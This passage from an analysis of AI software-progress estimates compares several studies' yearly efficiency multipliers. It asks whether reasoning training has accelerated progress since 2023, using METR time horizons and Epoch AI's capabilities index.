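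So 10× a year is believable for the two years in which reasoning training arrived. Sustaining that rate would require another gain of similar size about every two years. The same arithmetic leaves 3.2× a year unexplained in Lifland's estimate, or about 10× over two years, which reasoning training alone could account for. These calculations treat gains from small experiments as if they multiplied in full at the frontier, so they show only that the judgements can be reconciled.

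### Whether the rate has risen since 2023

The estimates based on data up to 2023 are 3× or less, while two of those based on later data are 6× and 16×. Software progress may have accelerated, but the later studies also include some gains from post-training, so they differ from the older ones in both period and method.

Estimates for roughly the same period vary widely with the method used. For 2023 to 2025, Mertens and colleagues get 3.5× a year, Ho and colleagues get 6× with their main method, and Scher gets 16×. Differences in method could therefore explain the whole gap between the older and newer figures, even if progress has not accelerated.

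Applying one method to different periods is a better test of whether progress has sped up. With METR's time horizons, the same formula gives software progress of about 3.8× a year for the trend since 2019 and about 16× for the trend since 2023, if compute grew equally fast in both. The acceleration that Ho and colleagues found around April 2024 is consistent with this but tentative. Mertens and colleagues, however, found no clear shared progress between their middle and last periods, although they left out reasoning models.

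Epoch AI's capabilities index supports the view that software progress has sped up, mainly because of reasoning training. Since September 2024, the frontier has gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training, while frontier training compute has kept growing at 5× a year. Assuming compute grew equally fast for both groups, the extra 8 points a year would be equivalent to another 10× increase in compute each year if ten times more compute adds 8 points, or 4.6× if it adds 12.

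That comparison probably exaggerates the change in training efficiency. Developers now put their best work into reasoning models, so models without reasoning may have fallen behind because they received less work. Longer answers and unrecorded post-training compute could also account for some of the gap.

A low average over a long period does not rule out a high rate now. Suppose software improved 2× a year for the first three years after GPT-3, then 10× a year until gpt-oss-20b came out 2.2 years later. The total gain would be about 1,270×, an average of 4× a year, which lies within Ho's range of 2× to 5× for that pair of models. A steady 4× a year would give about the same total, so comparing the two models cannot show whether progress sped up.
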